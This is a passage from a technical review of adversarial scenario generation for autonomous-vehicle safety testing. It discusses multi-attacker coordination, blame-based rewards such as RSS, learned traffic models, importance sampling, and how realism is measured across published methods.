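It is hard to tell how much contributor identification helped. It raised the tested car's failure rate from 56.7 to 69.2 percent with two adversaries. The rate rose more with one adversary, from 42.3 to 65.6 percent, even though there was no other adversary to distinguish it from. Some of the gain probably comes from differences between training runs.

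### What a clean driving record leaves out

Wachi treats the adversaries' own failure rate as a measure of how natural the scenarios are. The rate includes adversaries that crash on purpose, but it reflects only how each adversary's drive ended, not how it drove. An adversary that cuts across two lanes at full speed and still finishes safely does not count as a failure. In one episode that Wachi illustrates, an adversary makes the tested car hit a rock without touching anything itself.

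A coordinated squeeze scores well on this measure. In the middle-lane crash, the drivers who close the left and right gaps finish their trips unharmed, and the only adversary that collides is the one the tested car hits from behind. The personal reward does not discourage the neighbors either. It favors speed and staying near the intended path, and each neighbor closes its gap by speeding up a little in its own lane, so the move might even increase its reward.

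A likelihood penalty applies to every unusual move, so three small deviations add three small penalties. FailMaker's personal reward penalizes only lost speed, leaving the path and crashing, so deviations that cause none of these go unpenalized, however many drivers make them. The personal reward therefore removes individual recklessness but not coordination. To detect coordination, a researcher would have to compare the joint timing of the adversaries' moves with the timing in ordinary traffic.

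### One seed for two pedestrians

An actor can move unusually without affecting the outcome. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies adaptive stress testing, previously used on aircraft, to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. In one of its three scenarios, two pedestrians cross from opposite sides. At each step, the search sets 12 numbers: two accelerations for each pedestrian and four errors in the car's measurement of each one's position and velocity. The behavior model is a Gaussian centered on zero, with no correlation between the pedestrians, so an average pedestrian keeps a constant velocity.

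They ran two kinds of search. A tree search picks one random seed per step, as in the ACAS X tests, and that seed determines all 12 numbers. A learned policy instead chooses a separate center for each number's distribution. In both cases the car misses the first pedestrian and hits the second. Under the tree search, the first pedestrian holds course for a while and then accelerates hard toward the far side, whereas under the learned policy, the first pedestrian turns slightly at the start and then walks on almost undisturbed.

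The difference comes from the seed. A Gaussian draw lands within a tenth of a standard deviation of its mean about 8 percent of the time, so all six of a pedestrian's numbers land that close only about once in 4 million sets of draws. A seed that pushes the second pedestrian in a useful direction will therefore almost always push the first one too.

The tree search's result looks like two people behaving oddly at the same moment, when one of them is odd mainly because of how the search picks random numbers. An engineer who counted unusual actors would report a coordinated failure in which one pedestrian did nearly all the work. (The first pedestrian's slight turn under the learned policy did help a little, since it left the second pedestrian closer to the car, which reacts only to the nearest pedestrian in the road.)

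The learned policy also found a path with a smaller total penalty than the tree search did, 52 against 161. Part of the gap comes from sensor noise that the tree search could not reduce to zero. Without that noise, the tree search's penalty would have been 104.

The penalty for each step is log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance of all 12 numbers together. This favors simultaneous deviations over separate ones even more than the plain distance that Koren and Kochenderfer used. If each pedestrian deviates by three standard deviations, the total penalty is 1.7 when they deviate in the same step and 2.8 when they deviate in different steps.

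Koren and colleagues judged blame by hand. They blamed the pedestrian in the two-pedestrian scenario and in one where a lone pedestrian turns into the car's path, and saw nothing to repair in either. In the remaining scenario, a pedestrian starts four meters back and walks into the road almost undisturbed, with a total penalty of only 1.7. They blamed the car for this collision because it ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the curb, and they suggested extending its sensing range past the curb. They also proposed that future searches count only collisions for which the tested car is responsible.

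### Rewarding only the tested car's mistakes

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) puts that proposal into practice with responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), the driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built around their safe-distance formula. Under RSS, a situation becomes dangerous when two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Each must then make a proper response, such as braking at or above a set rate, and whoever fails to is responsible for the crash.

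Corso and colleagues count a collision as a failure only if the tested car responded improperly in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. For runs that end without such a failure, they replace the usual distance penalty with one based on the same fraction. (Their printed formula penalizes a run more when the car drove more improperly, which would steer the search the wrong way, so a sign is probably reversed.)

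The comparison used 1,000 runs sampled from each trained search. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash, as when a pedestrian walked into the side of a car that had slowed down. With the RSS reward, the car drove improperly at some point in every recorded crash, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. The definition of failure guarantees improper driving in every recorded crash, so the informative result is that the search still found many collisions under the stricter rule.

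In the illustrative crash, a pedestrian walks out and sensor noise keeps the car from stopping. Under RSS, the car is at fault, but the search selected the noise. RSS can therefore place fault on the car for a crash that depends on an implausible run of sensor errors.

This test had one pedestrian, so it cannot show how blame works when several actors contribute to a failure. A second test had two pedestrians and two cars, but its reward left out RSS and favored failures that differed from earlier ones. Ordinary adaptive stress testing returned 25 failures of a single kind, in which a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. With the variety reward, it returned 15 of these, four failures in which the lead car did not brake enough for a pedestrian, and six in which the second car came too close to the first.

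An RSS reward does not remove coordination, because it assigns blame by the tested car's conduct, regardless of how the other drivers came to act in the same second. In the middle-lane scene, it would still allow the three drivers to coordinate, because the tested car was following too closely and is at fault whatever they did.

### An attacker that stays within the rules

*Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) also uses blame to shape the attacker's own driving. It puts one attacker on a simulated three-lane highway. The attacker earns up to 1 point when the tested car crashes into any vehicle and is at fault, and half as much if the tested car tried to avoid the crash by braking hard or abandoning a lane change. The attacker loses up to 1 point when another car is at fault.

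Each setting ran for a million episodes. With ten surrounding cars, the tested car was at fault in 51 crashes without the attacker and 1,172 with it, about one episode in 850. It made no attempt to avoid 821 of the 1,172 crashes, though it always made one without the attacker. The attacker was less effective in denser traffic, with 755 such crashes among 15 cars and 677 among 20.

A search that controls only one attacker can still find failures that involve three vehicles. With ten surrounding cars, the tested car caused 78 crashes by changing lanes without trying to turn back, and in 35 of them it hit a car other than the attacker. However, the attacker has an advantage over a human driver because its inputs include the action the tested car has chosen.

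Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, count a crash against the tested car if a "careful and competent" driver would have avoided it in the same encounter. This standard comes from a United Nations regulation, and researchers have turned it into computer models. According to the paper, older generators mix avoidable crashes with ones that nobody could have prevented. Under the paper's main reference model of such a driver, 88.7 percent of the crashes generated by the new method were avoidable, about twice the share for the best older generator.

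The share of crashes that a careful driver could have avoided depends on the model used for that driver. It was 79.7 percent with a Japanese model and 97.1 percent with RSS, and 73.8 percent of the crashes were avoidable under both of these and the main model. With the main model, the share fell to 57.5 percent on German roundabouts, where braking alone resolves fewer conflicts.

This method has only one active attacker at a time, but the attacker can change. The software rescores the surrounding cars at every step, and in 12 to 16 percent of runs the attack passes from one car to another. One policy can then steer two cars in turn into the same failure, so more cars can take part in a failure than are attacking at any one moment.

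### Drivers who misjudge risk

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, drop the hostile goal altogether. Their adversary earns reward for speed and loses it for colliding, and it causes crashes because it misjudges the odds. The misjudgment comes from cumulative prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risky choices, which replaces a probability p with a weight:

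$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\eta}}{\left(p^{\eta} + (1-p)^{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta}}$$

When η is 1, the driver judges probabilities accurately, and smaller values are meant to represent drivers who underestimate likely events.

The tested car changes lanes at 20 meters per second in front of an adversary approaching at 20 to 30 meters per second. The researchers tried each adversary from the same 1,600 starting positions, which they sorted into three zones. In the "hesitant" zone, a crash happens only if the adversary slows down too timidly. In the "crazy" zone, it happens only if the adversary accelerates with hostile intent. The remaining positions make up the "reasonable" zone.

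An adversary rewarded only for collisions crashed from 1,392 of the starting positions, including 77 percent of those in the crazy zone. The adversary with η = 0.1 crashed from 323, including 69 percent of those in the reasonable zone and less than 3 percent of those in each other zone. With η = 0.9, the adversary crashed 167 times.

These zones are a rough test of realism, because the researchers drew them by judgment and they sort starting positions, not the driving that followed. The setting η = 0.1 is also hard to accept as a model of a person. At that setting, the formula gives a 90 percent chance of a crash a weight of 0.3 percent and a 1 percent chance a weight of 0.5 percent, so the driver worries less about a nearly certain crash than about a very unlikely one.

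The idea is still the most promising of these methods for avoiding staged coincidences, because it removes the shared goal. Several drivers of this type would gain nothing from the tested car's failure, so they would have no reason to set a trap. Giving them all the same low η would model a common cause, such as late-night fatigue, that makes many drivers careless at once. Liu and colleagues tested only one adversary, so how a group would behave is unknown.

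### Crashes that are nobody's fault

A reward based on blame assumes that one driver is at fault in each crash, but sometimes both are. Under the RSS rules, no collision can happen if every road user complies, so any collision has at least one violator, and it may have more. Of the 1,172 crashes blamed on the tested car in Zhang and colleagues' ten-car setting, the largest group, 504, happened when the tested car entered the middle lane from the left as another car entered it from the right. The researchers consider both drivers responsible, but they assign the blame using a Chinese traffic law that tells the driver on the left to yield. If the law told the driver on the right to yield instead, the attacker would lose points for the same crashes and learn to avoid them.

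Blame rules can also hide the tested car's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues hold the rear driver responsible for a collision within a lane. If the tested car brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind hits it, the attacker loses points. This penalty steers the search away from runs that would reveal the defect.

Some failures occur when several parties each do what they should. A search that only accepted failures with an individual at fault could have discarded the ACAS X coordination fault, for example. *CoSafe* (2026) describes a similar case in driving, where a safety layer overrides the decisions of several automated cars when it predicts a hazard. When the researchers switched off the layer's checks for deadlock, it still prevented collisions, but deadlocks rose above their original level as cars that had each acted to avoid a crash blocked one another.

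An engineer can avoid these omissions by leaving blame out of the reward and labeling each failure by blame afterward. But the search may then keep finding pedestrians who walk into stopped cars, which happened in all 25 failures in Corso and colleagues' test with the ordinary reward.

### Joint against independent control

A direct test of joint control would compare one search that steers all the adversaries with separate searches that each steer one, keeping the system under test, the behavior model and the number of simulated runs the same. No published experiment in driving or air traffic appears to have done this, though several have varied related factors.

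Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, measure what each attacker adds. They start with a model that has learned to imitate recorded traffic and give each surrounding car the role of attacker or background driver. If U(A) is the tested planner's score when the group A attacks, the credit for attacker i combines two quantities:

$$\Delta_i = U(A \setminus \{i\}) - U(A), \qquad \Delta_{\text{team}} = U(\varnothing) - U(A)$$

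The left term is the harm that disappears when attacker i goes back to normal driving, and the right term, the team term, is the harm done by the whole group. In the middle-lane trap, every driver would receive full individual credit. If two drivers could each cause the crash alone, neither would receive any individual credit, and the team term makes up for that.

The method picks one main attacker, looks for the best partner, and adds the partner only if a trained classifier predicts that the pair will do more harm than the main attacker alone. An engineer could use the predicted increase in harm to judge, scene by scene, whether a failure needs two attacking cars. But this measure compares one attacker with two under the same policy, and doesn't cover two attackers trained separately.

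The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *CoSafe*, which studies protection instead of attack. It kept the cars' perception and hazard assessment the same and varied only the method of choosing overrides. Choosing them jointly for the whole scene gave a driving score 61 percent higher than letting each car pick its own best override, and 11 percent higher than giving the cars a fixed order of priority. When each car picked for itself, the collision rate was nearly four times the rate without any safety layer, because the cars' choices conflicted.

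Joint choice clearly matters when several moves have to fit together. The same result shows that cars choosing independently can cause crashes without any hostile plan, so a failure with several contributors is not necessarily staged. The fixed order of priority recovered most of the difference between separate and joint choice. Human drivers have similar conventions, such as rules about who yields, and could use them to coordinate without a common controller.

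Other experiments vary the number of cars. In *ScenePilot* (2026), one trained attacker made the tested car crash in 89 percent of simulated left turns across traffic, and in 91 percent after the researchers added 30 or 50 ordinary cars. The rate had little room to rise from 89 percent. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports the best results when four vehicles were disturbed and 82 percent of runs ended in a collision. The researchers suspect that disturbing more vehicles turns a coordinated threat into "easily avoidable chaos".

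*Challenger* (2025) adds attackers one at a time, planning each new attacker's path in a scene that already contains the earlier ones. A later attacker can therefore exploit what an earlier one is about to do. The paper describes the attackers as independently optimized, but this is one-way coordination, and a fair test of independent control would have to rule it out.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, argue that optimizing every car jointly is unnecessary and can even get in the way. Their editor changes one car at a time and produced collisions in 7.8 percent of scenarios, against 4.3 percent for Rempe and colleagues' method, which adjusts all the cars together. However, the editor can also add cars and obstacles and replace a car's whole path. A version that could not add or replace cars and lacked the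 researchers' new risk score reached only 3.2 percent, so the advantage seems to come from these extra features rather than from editing the cars separately. The editor is also a single policy that sees the whole scene, so it could still coordinate several cars to form a trap while changing them one at a time.

A direct test would need to compare joint and separate control at several budgets of simulation runs. With few runs, separate searches might find more failures, because each has far fewer moves to learn about than a joint search. With enough runs, the joint search should catch up. Researchers would then have to rerun each failure with some of the drivers behaving normally to check whether it needed more than one adversarial driver, because searches with equal failure counts could differ greatly in how many did.

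## Driving experiments with learned models of human behavior

A personal reward or a blame rule is a researcher's guess about what keeps a simulated driver believable. Researchers can also train a neural network on recordings of real traffic, such as the large set released by the self-driving car company Waymo, to predict which paths a driver is likely to take in a given scene. A search limited to those paths can't make a car spin on the spot to hit its target. It may still be able to make three ordinary cars close in on the target at the same moment, depending on how the network and the search treat the drivers as a group.

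### Two ways to hold a search to recorded traffic

The simpler way is to have the search choose from a list of predicted paths. The network takes the road map and the last second or so of everyone's motion, and returns a few dozen possible paths for each vehicle, with a probability for each path. The search then picks a path for the attacker that is both fairly probable and likely to end in a collision. An attacker limited to 32 paths can't do anything stranger than the strangest of them. But three attackers have 32,768 combinations of paths, and separate lists don't show which paths are likely to occur together.

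The other way is to search inside the network. Rempe and colleagues started this line of work with STRIVE in 2022. Their network compresses each vehicle's future path into a short code and can turn any code back into a path. Codes for unusual driving lie farther from the middle of the learned distribution than codes for common driving. The search starts with the codes of a recorded scene and adjusts them until a vehicle hits the tested car, while a penalty pulls the codes back toward the middle.

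STRIVE's penalty on unlikely behavior is weakest for the vehicle closest to causing the crash, so it tends to produce one odd driver among normal ones. The network also computes all the paths together, which lets the other cars brake when the attacker swerves. But the penalty is a sum over each vehicle's separate code, so two moves that are each common count as common together, even if they rarely occur together.

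### Several attackers, chosen separately

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-attacker*, use a language model to decide which vehicles should attack. The model writes a short program that ranks the vehicles in a scene, sees how often the resulting attacks succeed, and revises the program. A trajectory network then lists candidate paths for the chosen attackers. The researchers assume that the vehicles' futures are independent, and choose the paths that maximize

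$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(Y_i \mid X)\; P(Y^{\text{ego}} \mid X)\; P(C \mid Y^{\text{ego}}, Y_i)$$

Here X is the scene so far, Yᵢ is the path of attacker i, Y^ego is the path of the tested car, and C is a collision.

The independence assumption misjudges how probable a joint maneuver is, as it does in a likelihood penalty, but here it also limits what the attackers can plan. For a given path of the tested car, a product of separate terms is largest when each term is largest, so each attacker picks its best path as if the others were not there. The last factor covers only a crash between the tested car and attacker i. In the middle-lane scene, the objective would not reward the driver on the left for filling a gap so that another car could hit the tested car. The attackers may still arrive together, because they all aim at the same predicted path.

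The table gives the percentage of scenes that ended in a collision. The tested car replays its recorded path in the first row, and a learned policy drives it in the second.

| Tested car | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers | 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays its recorded path | 63.5 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Drives by a learned policy | 45.0 | 50.8 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 54.8 |

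If two attackers each succeeded independently in 63.5 percent of scenes, at least one would succeed in 87 percent, close to the 90.4 percent in the first row. The same calculation gives 70 percent for the learned policy, which crashed in only 51 percent. A car that replays a recording cannot react, so every extra attacker is another chance to hit it. The learned policy can brake, so it probably escapes both attackers in many of the same scenes. The large gain from a second attacker thus depends mostly on the target being unable to react.

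To measure realism, Mei and colleagues compared the attackers' accelerations with recorded ones using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.011 for their method, 0.052 for randomly chosen attackers, and 0.008 for attackers chosen by a formula for how strongly a moving vehicle affects its surroundings. The rate of abnormal jerk, or sudden change in acceleration, was 1.8 percent for their method and 3.2 percent for the random attackers. Both metrics measure how each attacker drives, not how the attackers' moves relate to one another.

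The two-attacker scenes were nevertheless useful for training. A policy trained on them crashed in 8.8 percent of ordinary recorded scenes, compared with 13.3 percent after training against one attacker and 22.6 percent after training on recordings alone. But it completed slightly less of its routes than the policy trained against one attacker (75.4 percent against 78.6), and the researchers suspect that the extra pressure made it more conservative.

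### One attacker with helpers

In other systems, several road users cooperate but only one is the threat. SCENGE, from *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, first uses a language model to generate one attacker, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck. The model draws on 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 typical situations that precede crashes. The software then adds ten background vehicles, picks the four with the most influence on the scene, and shifts 60 percent of each one's path. This brings the four vehicles close to the tested car and into its line of sight to the attacker.

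No learned traffic model constrains the helpers. The search penalizes abrupt changes of motion and takes small steps, so the helpers drive smoothly, but it does not measure how often people drive that way. In the final test, the helpers also follow their new paths exactly and cannot respond to the tested car.

SCENGE's collision rate was 82 percent, against 75.1 percent for the best older method, averaged over eight kinds of scene and three learned driving policies. The helpers account for little of this difference. With two of them instead of four, the rate was 80.3 percent. LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model, scored 87.7 points on ordinary routes, 83.7 with the attacker alone and 80.4 with the helpers added. The last two scores have margins of about five points, so the drop from adding the helpers could be noise.

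The researchers also staged two of the hazards on a closed road with a real vehicle, 15 times each. The vehicle reacted too late to a hidden pedestrian in 11 runs, and in nine runs it did not change course for a scooter that sped up as the vehicle turned left. These results are good evidence that the weaknesses exist outside the simulator. However, each hazard involved only one moving attacker, so the road tests provide no evidence on whether the actions of four other drivers would ever combine to make a hazard worse.

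*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) assigns the roles explicitly. A language model trained on 1,500 examples of how collisions arise selects one primary adversary and up to two support vehicles. The primary adversary may hit the tested car, while the support vehicles may block the car's escape routes but must not touch it. A trajectory network generates 32 candidate paths per vehicle, and the software discards any that break its rules on roads, signals and dynamics.

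If the tested car escapes, the software identifies how and tries again, up to five times. After an escape by steering, it blocks the sides more strongly, and after early braking, it delays the threat to leave less room to brake. Against three kinds of reactive controller, these retries raised the collision rate from 39–47 percent to 52–55 percent. The procedure nearly describes how to create the middle-lane trap, with the driver ahead as the primary adversary and the two neighbors as support.

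The roles do make a crash easier to explain. When the researchers removed the language model and let up to three vehicles attack without roles, 93.0 percent of the scenes ended in a collision, but 43.6 percent involved collisions with more than one vehicle. With roles and only one vehicle assigned to collide, 92.6 percent ended in a collision and none involved multiple collisions. Wang and colleagues regard the multiple collisions as artifacts that blur responsibility.

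Knowing which vehicle caused the crash doesn't make the coincidence any more likely, though, because the two support vehicles still have to block the right lanes at the right time. The rule also excludes some believable crashes, since several vehicles hit others in a real pileup.

The 92.6 percent collision rate applies to a tested car that replays its recording. Against a learned policy, the rate was 39.0 percent. The 92.6 percent also comes from a setting that enforced traffic rules but no physical limits, where the rate of acceleration violations was 89.8 percent. Adding the physical limits cut the violation rate to 13.0 percent but lowered the collision rate only to 92.4 percent, so the attack did not depend on impossible accelerations.

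The attackers' speeds matched recorded speeds much better than those of seven rival methods. Their accelerations matched worse than those of all but one. (The rivals' figures come from earlier papers with a similar setup, so small differences mean little.)

### Drivers who follow a shared signal

In TrafficGamer, by Qiao, Quan and colleagues (2024), each simulated driver's goals are to reach a destination, stay in lane, keep to the speed limit and avoid collisions. There is no attacker, and danger arises because several drivers need the same piece of road. The system searches for a coarse correlated equilibrium among the drivers.

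Suppose that a random signal picks a combination of moves a = (a₁, …, aₙ) from a distribution σ and gives each driver its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no driver does better on average by deciding beforehand to ignore the signal and make some fixed move:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\big[u_i(a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \quad \text{for every driver } i \text{ and every move } a_i'$$

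Here uᵢ is driver i's payoff, and a₋ᵢ stands for the moves of everyone else.

A traffic light is the standard example. When two drivers meet at a crossing, one who crosses alone gains 1, one who waits gets 0, and if both cross, each loses 10. If a light lets one of them through at random, each averages 0.5. If the other driver obeys the light, a driver who always crosses averages −4.5 and one who always waits gets 0, so neither gains by disobeying. Without a light, in the symmetric equilibrium each driver crosses with probability 1/11, and they collide on average once in 121 meetings.

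Qiao and colleagues reject the correlated equilibrium because, in their account, it needs an exact public signal that traffic rarely supplies. They argue that the less strict coarse correlated equilibrium needs only rough signals, such as a warning of an obstacle ahead. In the usual definitions, a correlated equilibrium requires that drivers still want to follow an instruction after hearing it, while the coarse version requires only that they want to commit to following it beforehand. The coarse version therefore allows instructions that a driver would refuse on hearing them. Both versions assume that the instructions come from a common source, such as a traffic light, and it is unclear what would serve as that source on an open road.

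In TrafficGamer, that source appears to be shared history, because each driver's policy takes as input its own view and the past observations and moves of all the vehicles. Real drivers share some signals, including brake lights and the sight of a queue, but not a memory of what everyone else has seen.

The simulated drivers stay close to human ones because training starts from a network that has learned to imitate recorded traffic and penalizes drivers for deviating from it. The engineer can then set how much distance the drivers must keep and how willing they are to take risks.

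The researchers estimated how far the drivers were from equilibrium by retraining one driver at a time, with the others fixed, and measuring how much its reward increased. The average gain was between 3.3 and 5.9 across six road layouts, and in three of them it was the lowest of the seven methods. For one of the networks that only imitate recordings, the average gain ranged from 11 to 40.

The trajectories were more varied than those of the other methods, with a diversity score of 2.0 against 0.58 for the runner-up. The researchers judge their realism comparable to that of imitation methods, based on speed, acceleration, steering and the distance between vehicles, but not collision rates. The drivers learned together but lose reward for colliding, so any crash they cause is a by-product of competition, and engineers can't treat it as a coordinated attack on the tested car.

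### Changing one driver at a critical moment

None of these success rates is an estimate of how often such a crash would happen on a road.

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) obtain that estimate by changing very little of the traffic. Their simulated drivers draw their moves from a model of recorded driving. At each moment, the software calculates which moves by nearby vehicles would endanger the tested car and how often human drivers make them. Most of the time there are no such moves, and every simulated vehicle follows the model. When there are, the software raises the probability of the dangerous move for the critical vehicle, and the other vehicles continue as before.

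Importance sampling then corrects the result. If the behavior model gives a cut-in a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the test raises it to 1 in 2, a crash that follows counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

Changing few moves keeps the estimate stable, because each changed move contributes a weight and these weights multiply. Suppose a test altered ten drivers at each of 100 steps, and each alteration shifted the weight up or down by about 10 percent. The product of the 1,000 weights would typically differ from 1 by a factor of more than 20 in either direction, and a few runs with huge weights would determine the estimate.

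In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) train the attacker with reinforcement learning, dropping uneventful steps from the training data so that the rare critical ones are not lost. They report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with unmodified traffic, and they also tried the method with a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles.

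In the middle-lane scene, a test of this kind would make the driver ahead brake hard quite often, while the neighboring drivers kept filling gaps at their ordinary rate. If the behavior model treats the neighbors as independent, both gaps close in the same second about once in a million hard stops. The test would then produce the trap about as often as one bad driver and ordinary luck can, and each case would be weighted to correct for the extra braking. As with any importance sampling, errors in the behavior model carry over into the estimate.

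### Changing only the starting scene

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, leave everyone's driving unchanged and search for dangerous initial scenes. They point out that recordings are often poor starting points. In Waymo's data, the recording car never moves in 20 percent of the clips, and 30 percent of the opening frames have no other road user within ten meters of it.

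AdvScene first learns to generate realistic opening scenes, including each road user's position, speed and destination. A second stage learns to insert one extra road user where a collision or near miss is likely. The rest of the scene stays as generated, and fixed driving policies control every road user during the run. An insertion earns the full reward if the front of the tested car hits another road user while the car is moving, and a smaller one for a near miss. Scenes in which the tested car and the inserted road user collide within the first second don't count, because the tested car would have no time to respond. Across 12 combinations of driving policies, the researchers report a substantial rise in collisions that were the tested car's fault and in moments less than three seconds from a collision.

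The fault rule is crude, because a driver who cuts in sharply and gets hit from behind also touches the front of the tested car. But the method lets an engineer inspect the coincidence behind a crash. If the driving policies are believable, nobody does anything odd during the run, and the only unlikely thing is that these road users were in these places with these destinations. When the search starts from a fixed scene, an ordinary likelihood penalty leaves out the probability of that initial arrangement. AdvScene inserts only one road user, so it could add the last member of a middle-lane formation but not create the whole formation.

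A penalty keeps the inserted road user close to the behavior learned in the first stage, holding the KL divergence between the two versions near 0.5. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay low even when a rare event becomes much more common. If the figure covered the whole scene, an arrangement that the realistic version produced once in 1,000 scenes could appear in about one scene in eight. TrafficGamer's penalty for straying from imitation has the same weakness.

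### What an attacker gives up for realism

Most of these generators fix in advance how much realism they will trade for danger. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, leave the choice to the user. Their generator, SAGE, starts with a trained trajectory network and makes two altered copies, one that mostly favors dangerous paths and one that mostly favors natural ones. Both networks have the same structure, so the user can average their internal weights:

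$$\theta(\lambda) = (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

At λ = 0 the result is the natural version, at λ = 1 the dangerous one, and any value in between gives a compromise without retraining. Vehicles must stay on the road at every value of λ. Nie and colleagues argue that a path through a building is invalid, and that treating it as merely less desirable lets a generator create danger through impossible driving.

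The KG-ASG paper compares SAGE at its most aggressive setting with CAT, an older method that picks the candidate path with the highest chance of a collision.

| | CAT | SAGE, most aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, tested car replays its path (percent) | 91.4 | 76.2 |
| Collisions, learned policy drives (percent) | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Penalty for hitting unrelated objects | 2.47 | 0.73 |
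| Penalty for crossing lines | 9.08 | 1.08 |
| Distance from recorded accelerations | 1.56 | 2.10 |

(The last three rows refer to the test with the replayed path, and lower is better.)

The more realistic SAGE had a success rate 15 points lower than CAT's against a car that could not react, but only two points lower against one that could. Much of CAT's lead came from driving that no road user could or would do, which hardly helps against a car that can react. SAGE was not more realistic on every measure, since its accelerations were further from the recorded ones than CAT's. KG-ASG's success against a replayed path fell from 96.2 to 92.4 percent when the researchers switched on all of its rules and physical limits, a small drop similar to SAGE's two-point gap.

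SAGE alters the path of a single opponent. With several opponents, the trade-off between realism and danger could look better than it is. A group can divide a dangerous maneuver into small parts, as the nine Gaussian drivers did, so a realism score that rates each driver separately rises as the group becomes more coordinated.

### Realistic one by one, unrealistic together

A forecasting model is marginal if it predicts each vehicle separately, and joint if it gives probabilities to combinations of moves. Suppose that in recordings of two cars meeting at a stop sign, one always goes while the other waits, and each goes first half of the time. A marginal model correctly learns that each driver goes with probability 1/2. If a simulator draws the two moves separately, both cars go in a quarter of the runs and neither goes in another quarter, although the recordings contain neither outcome. This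 model still gets the best possible score if drivers are scored one at a time. Only scoring the pair reveals the error, because the marginal model gives each recorded outcome a probability of 1/4, while a good joint model gives it 1/2.

An attacker can exploit such a model by having both cars go, which earns a good likelihood for a crash that never happens.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) designed *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, a public benchmark for simulated traffic, partly to improve on scores of this kind. An entry simulates the next eight seconds of each recorded scene 32 times, moving all the road users together. It is scored on how probable the real outcome is, judging by the 32 simulations. The score covers speed and acceleration, as well as collisions, the distance to the nearest object and the time to collision, which depend on more than one road user. The stop-sign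 simulator would lose points for its collisions.

These interactive measures still concern each road user and whatever is nearest to it, and the benchmark averages them over road users. They can detect two overlapping cars but are much less suited to detecting that three cars, none unusually close to its neighbor, moved in the same second for no reason.

The systems that stage collisions use weaker checks, as the table shows. The collision rates cannot be compared across rows because the simulators, scenes and driving policies differ.

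| System | Disturbed road users | Collisions, replayed path (percent) | Collisions, learned policy (percent) | Evidence of realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-attacker | Two attackers, paths chosen separately | 90.4 | 50.8 | Acceleration and jerk of the attackers |
| SCENGE | One attacker and four helpers | Not tested | 82.0 | Ratings by drivers |
| KG-ASG | One attacker and up to two helpers | 92.6 | 39.0 | Speed, acceleration and turning |
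| TrafficGamer | All chosen drivers, none hostile | Not given | Not given | Speed, acceleration, steering and spacing |

Suppose each of the tested car's two neighbors closes a gap in 1 percent of recorded seconds, independently of the other. A generator could keep each neighbor's rate the same but make both always close their gaps in the same second. Every histogram of speed, acceleration or turning would match the recordings, but simultaneous closures would rise from once in 10,000 seconds to once in 100. TrafficGamer's measure of spacing might detect part of the change, since the cars would end up closer together more often. A researcher could test for it directly by comparing how often two neighbors close gaps within a second of each other in recorded and generated scenes.

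People can judge a whole scene at once, as 30 licensed drivers did in the SCENGE study. Each driver watched 40 generated clips and rated them on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 4.77 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. If the drivers gave only whole-number ratings, at least three quarters of the plausibility ratings were fives.

Ratings that high make it hard to distinguish good scenes from better ones. The researchers report no ratings of recorded traffic or of contrived scenes, which would have shown whether these drivers ever call anything implausible. Drivers also cannot judge from a clip how rare a scene is. A driver who watches the middle-lane crash can recognize all three moves but cannot tell that they coincide once in 28 million hours.

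### Few crashes to learn from

The networks' probabilities come from recordings that contain hardly any crashes. Qiao and colleagues report that Waymo's dataset has more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds, or about 560 hours. If every scene held 50 moving vehicles, that would be 28,000 hours of driving. At one fatal accident per million hours, the chance that the data include one is about 3 percent. Near misses are more common, but Qiao and colleagues note that high-risk events are still underrepresented, so models trained by imitation make larger errors and crash more often.

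A trajectory network will still give a probability for a car that cuts across two lanes at the last moment, by extrapolating from calmer driving.

The search makes this worse because it looks for crashes that the model rates as probable, which favors those whose probability the model overstates. Suppose 1,000 different crashes are all equally likely in reality, and the model's estimate for each is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The model will usually overstate the probability of the top-ranked crash by a factor of about 1,600. Three attackers with 32 candidate paths each give 32,768 combinations, and if the errors are the same size, the overstatement grows to a factor of about 12,000. Steering more vehicles together therefore gives the search more chances to find both crashes and errors in the model.

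## What accident records and real incidents show about coordination

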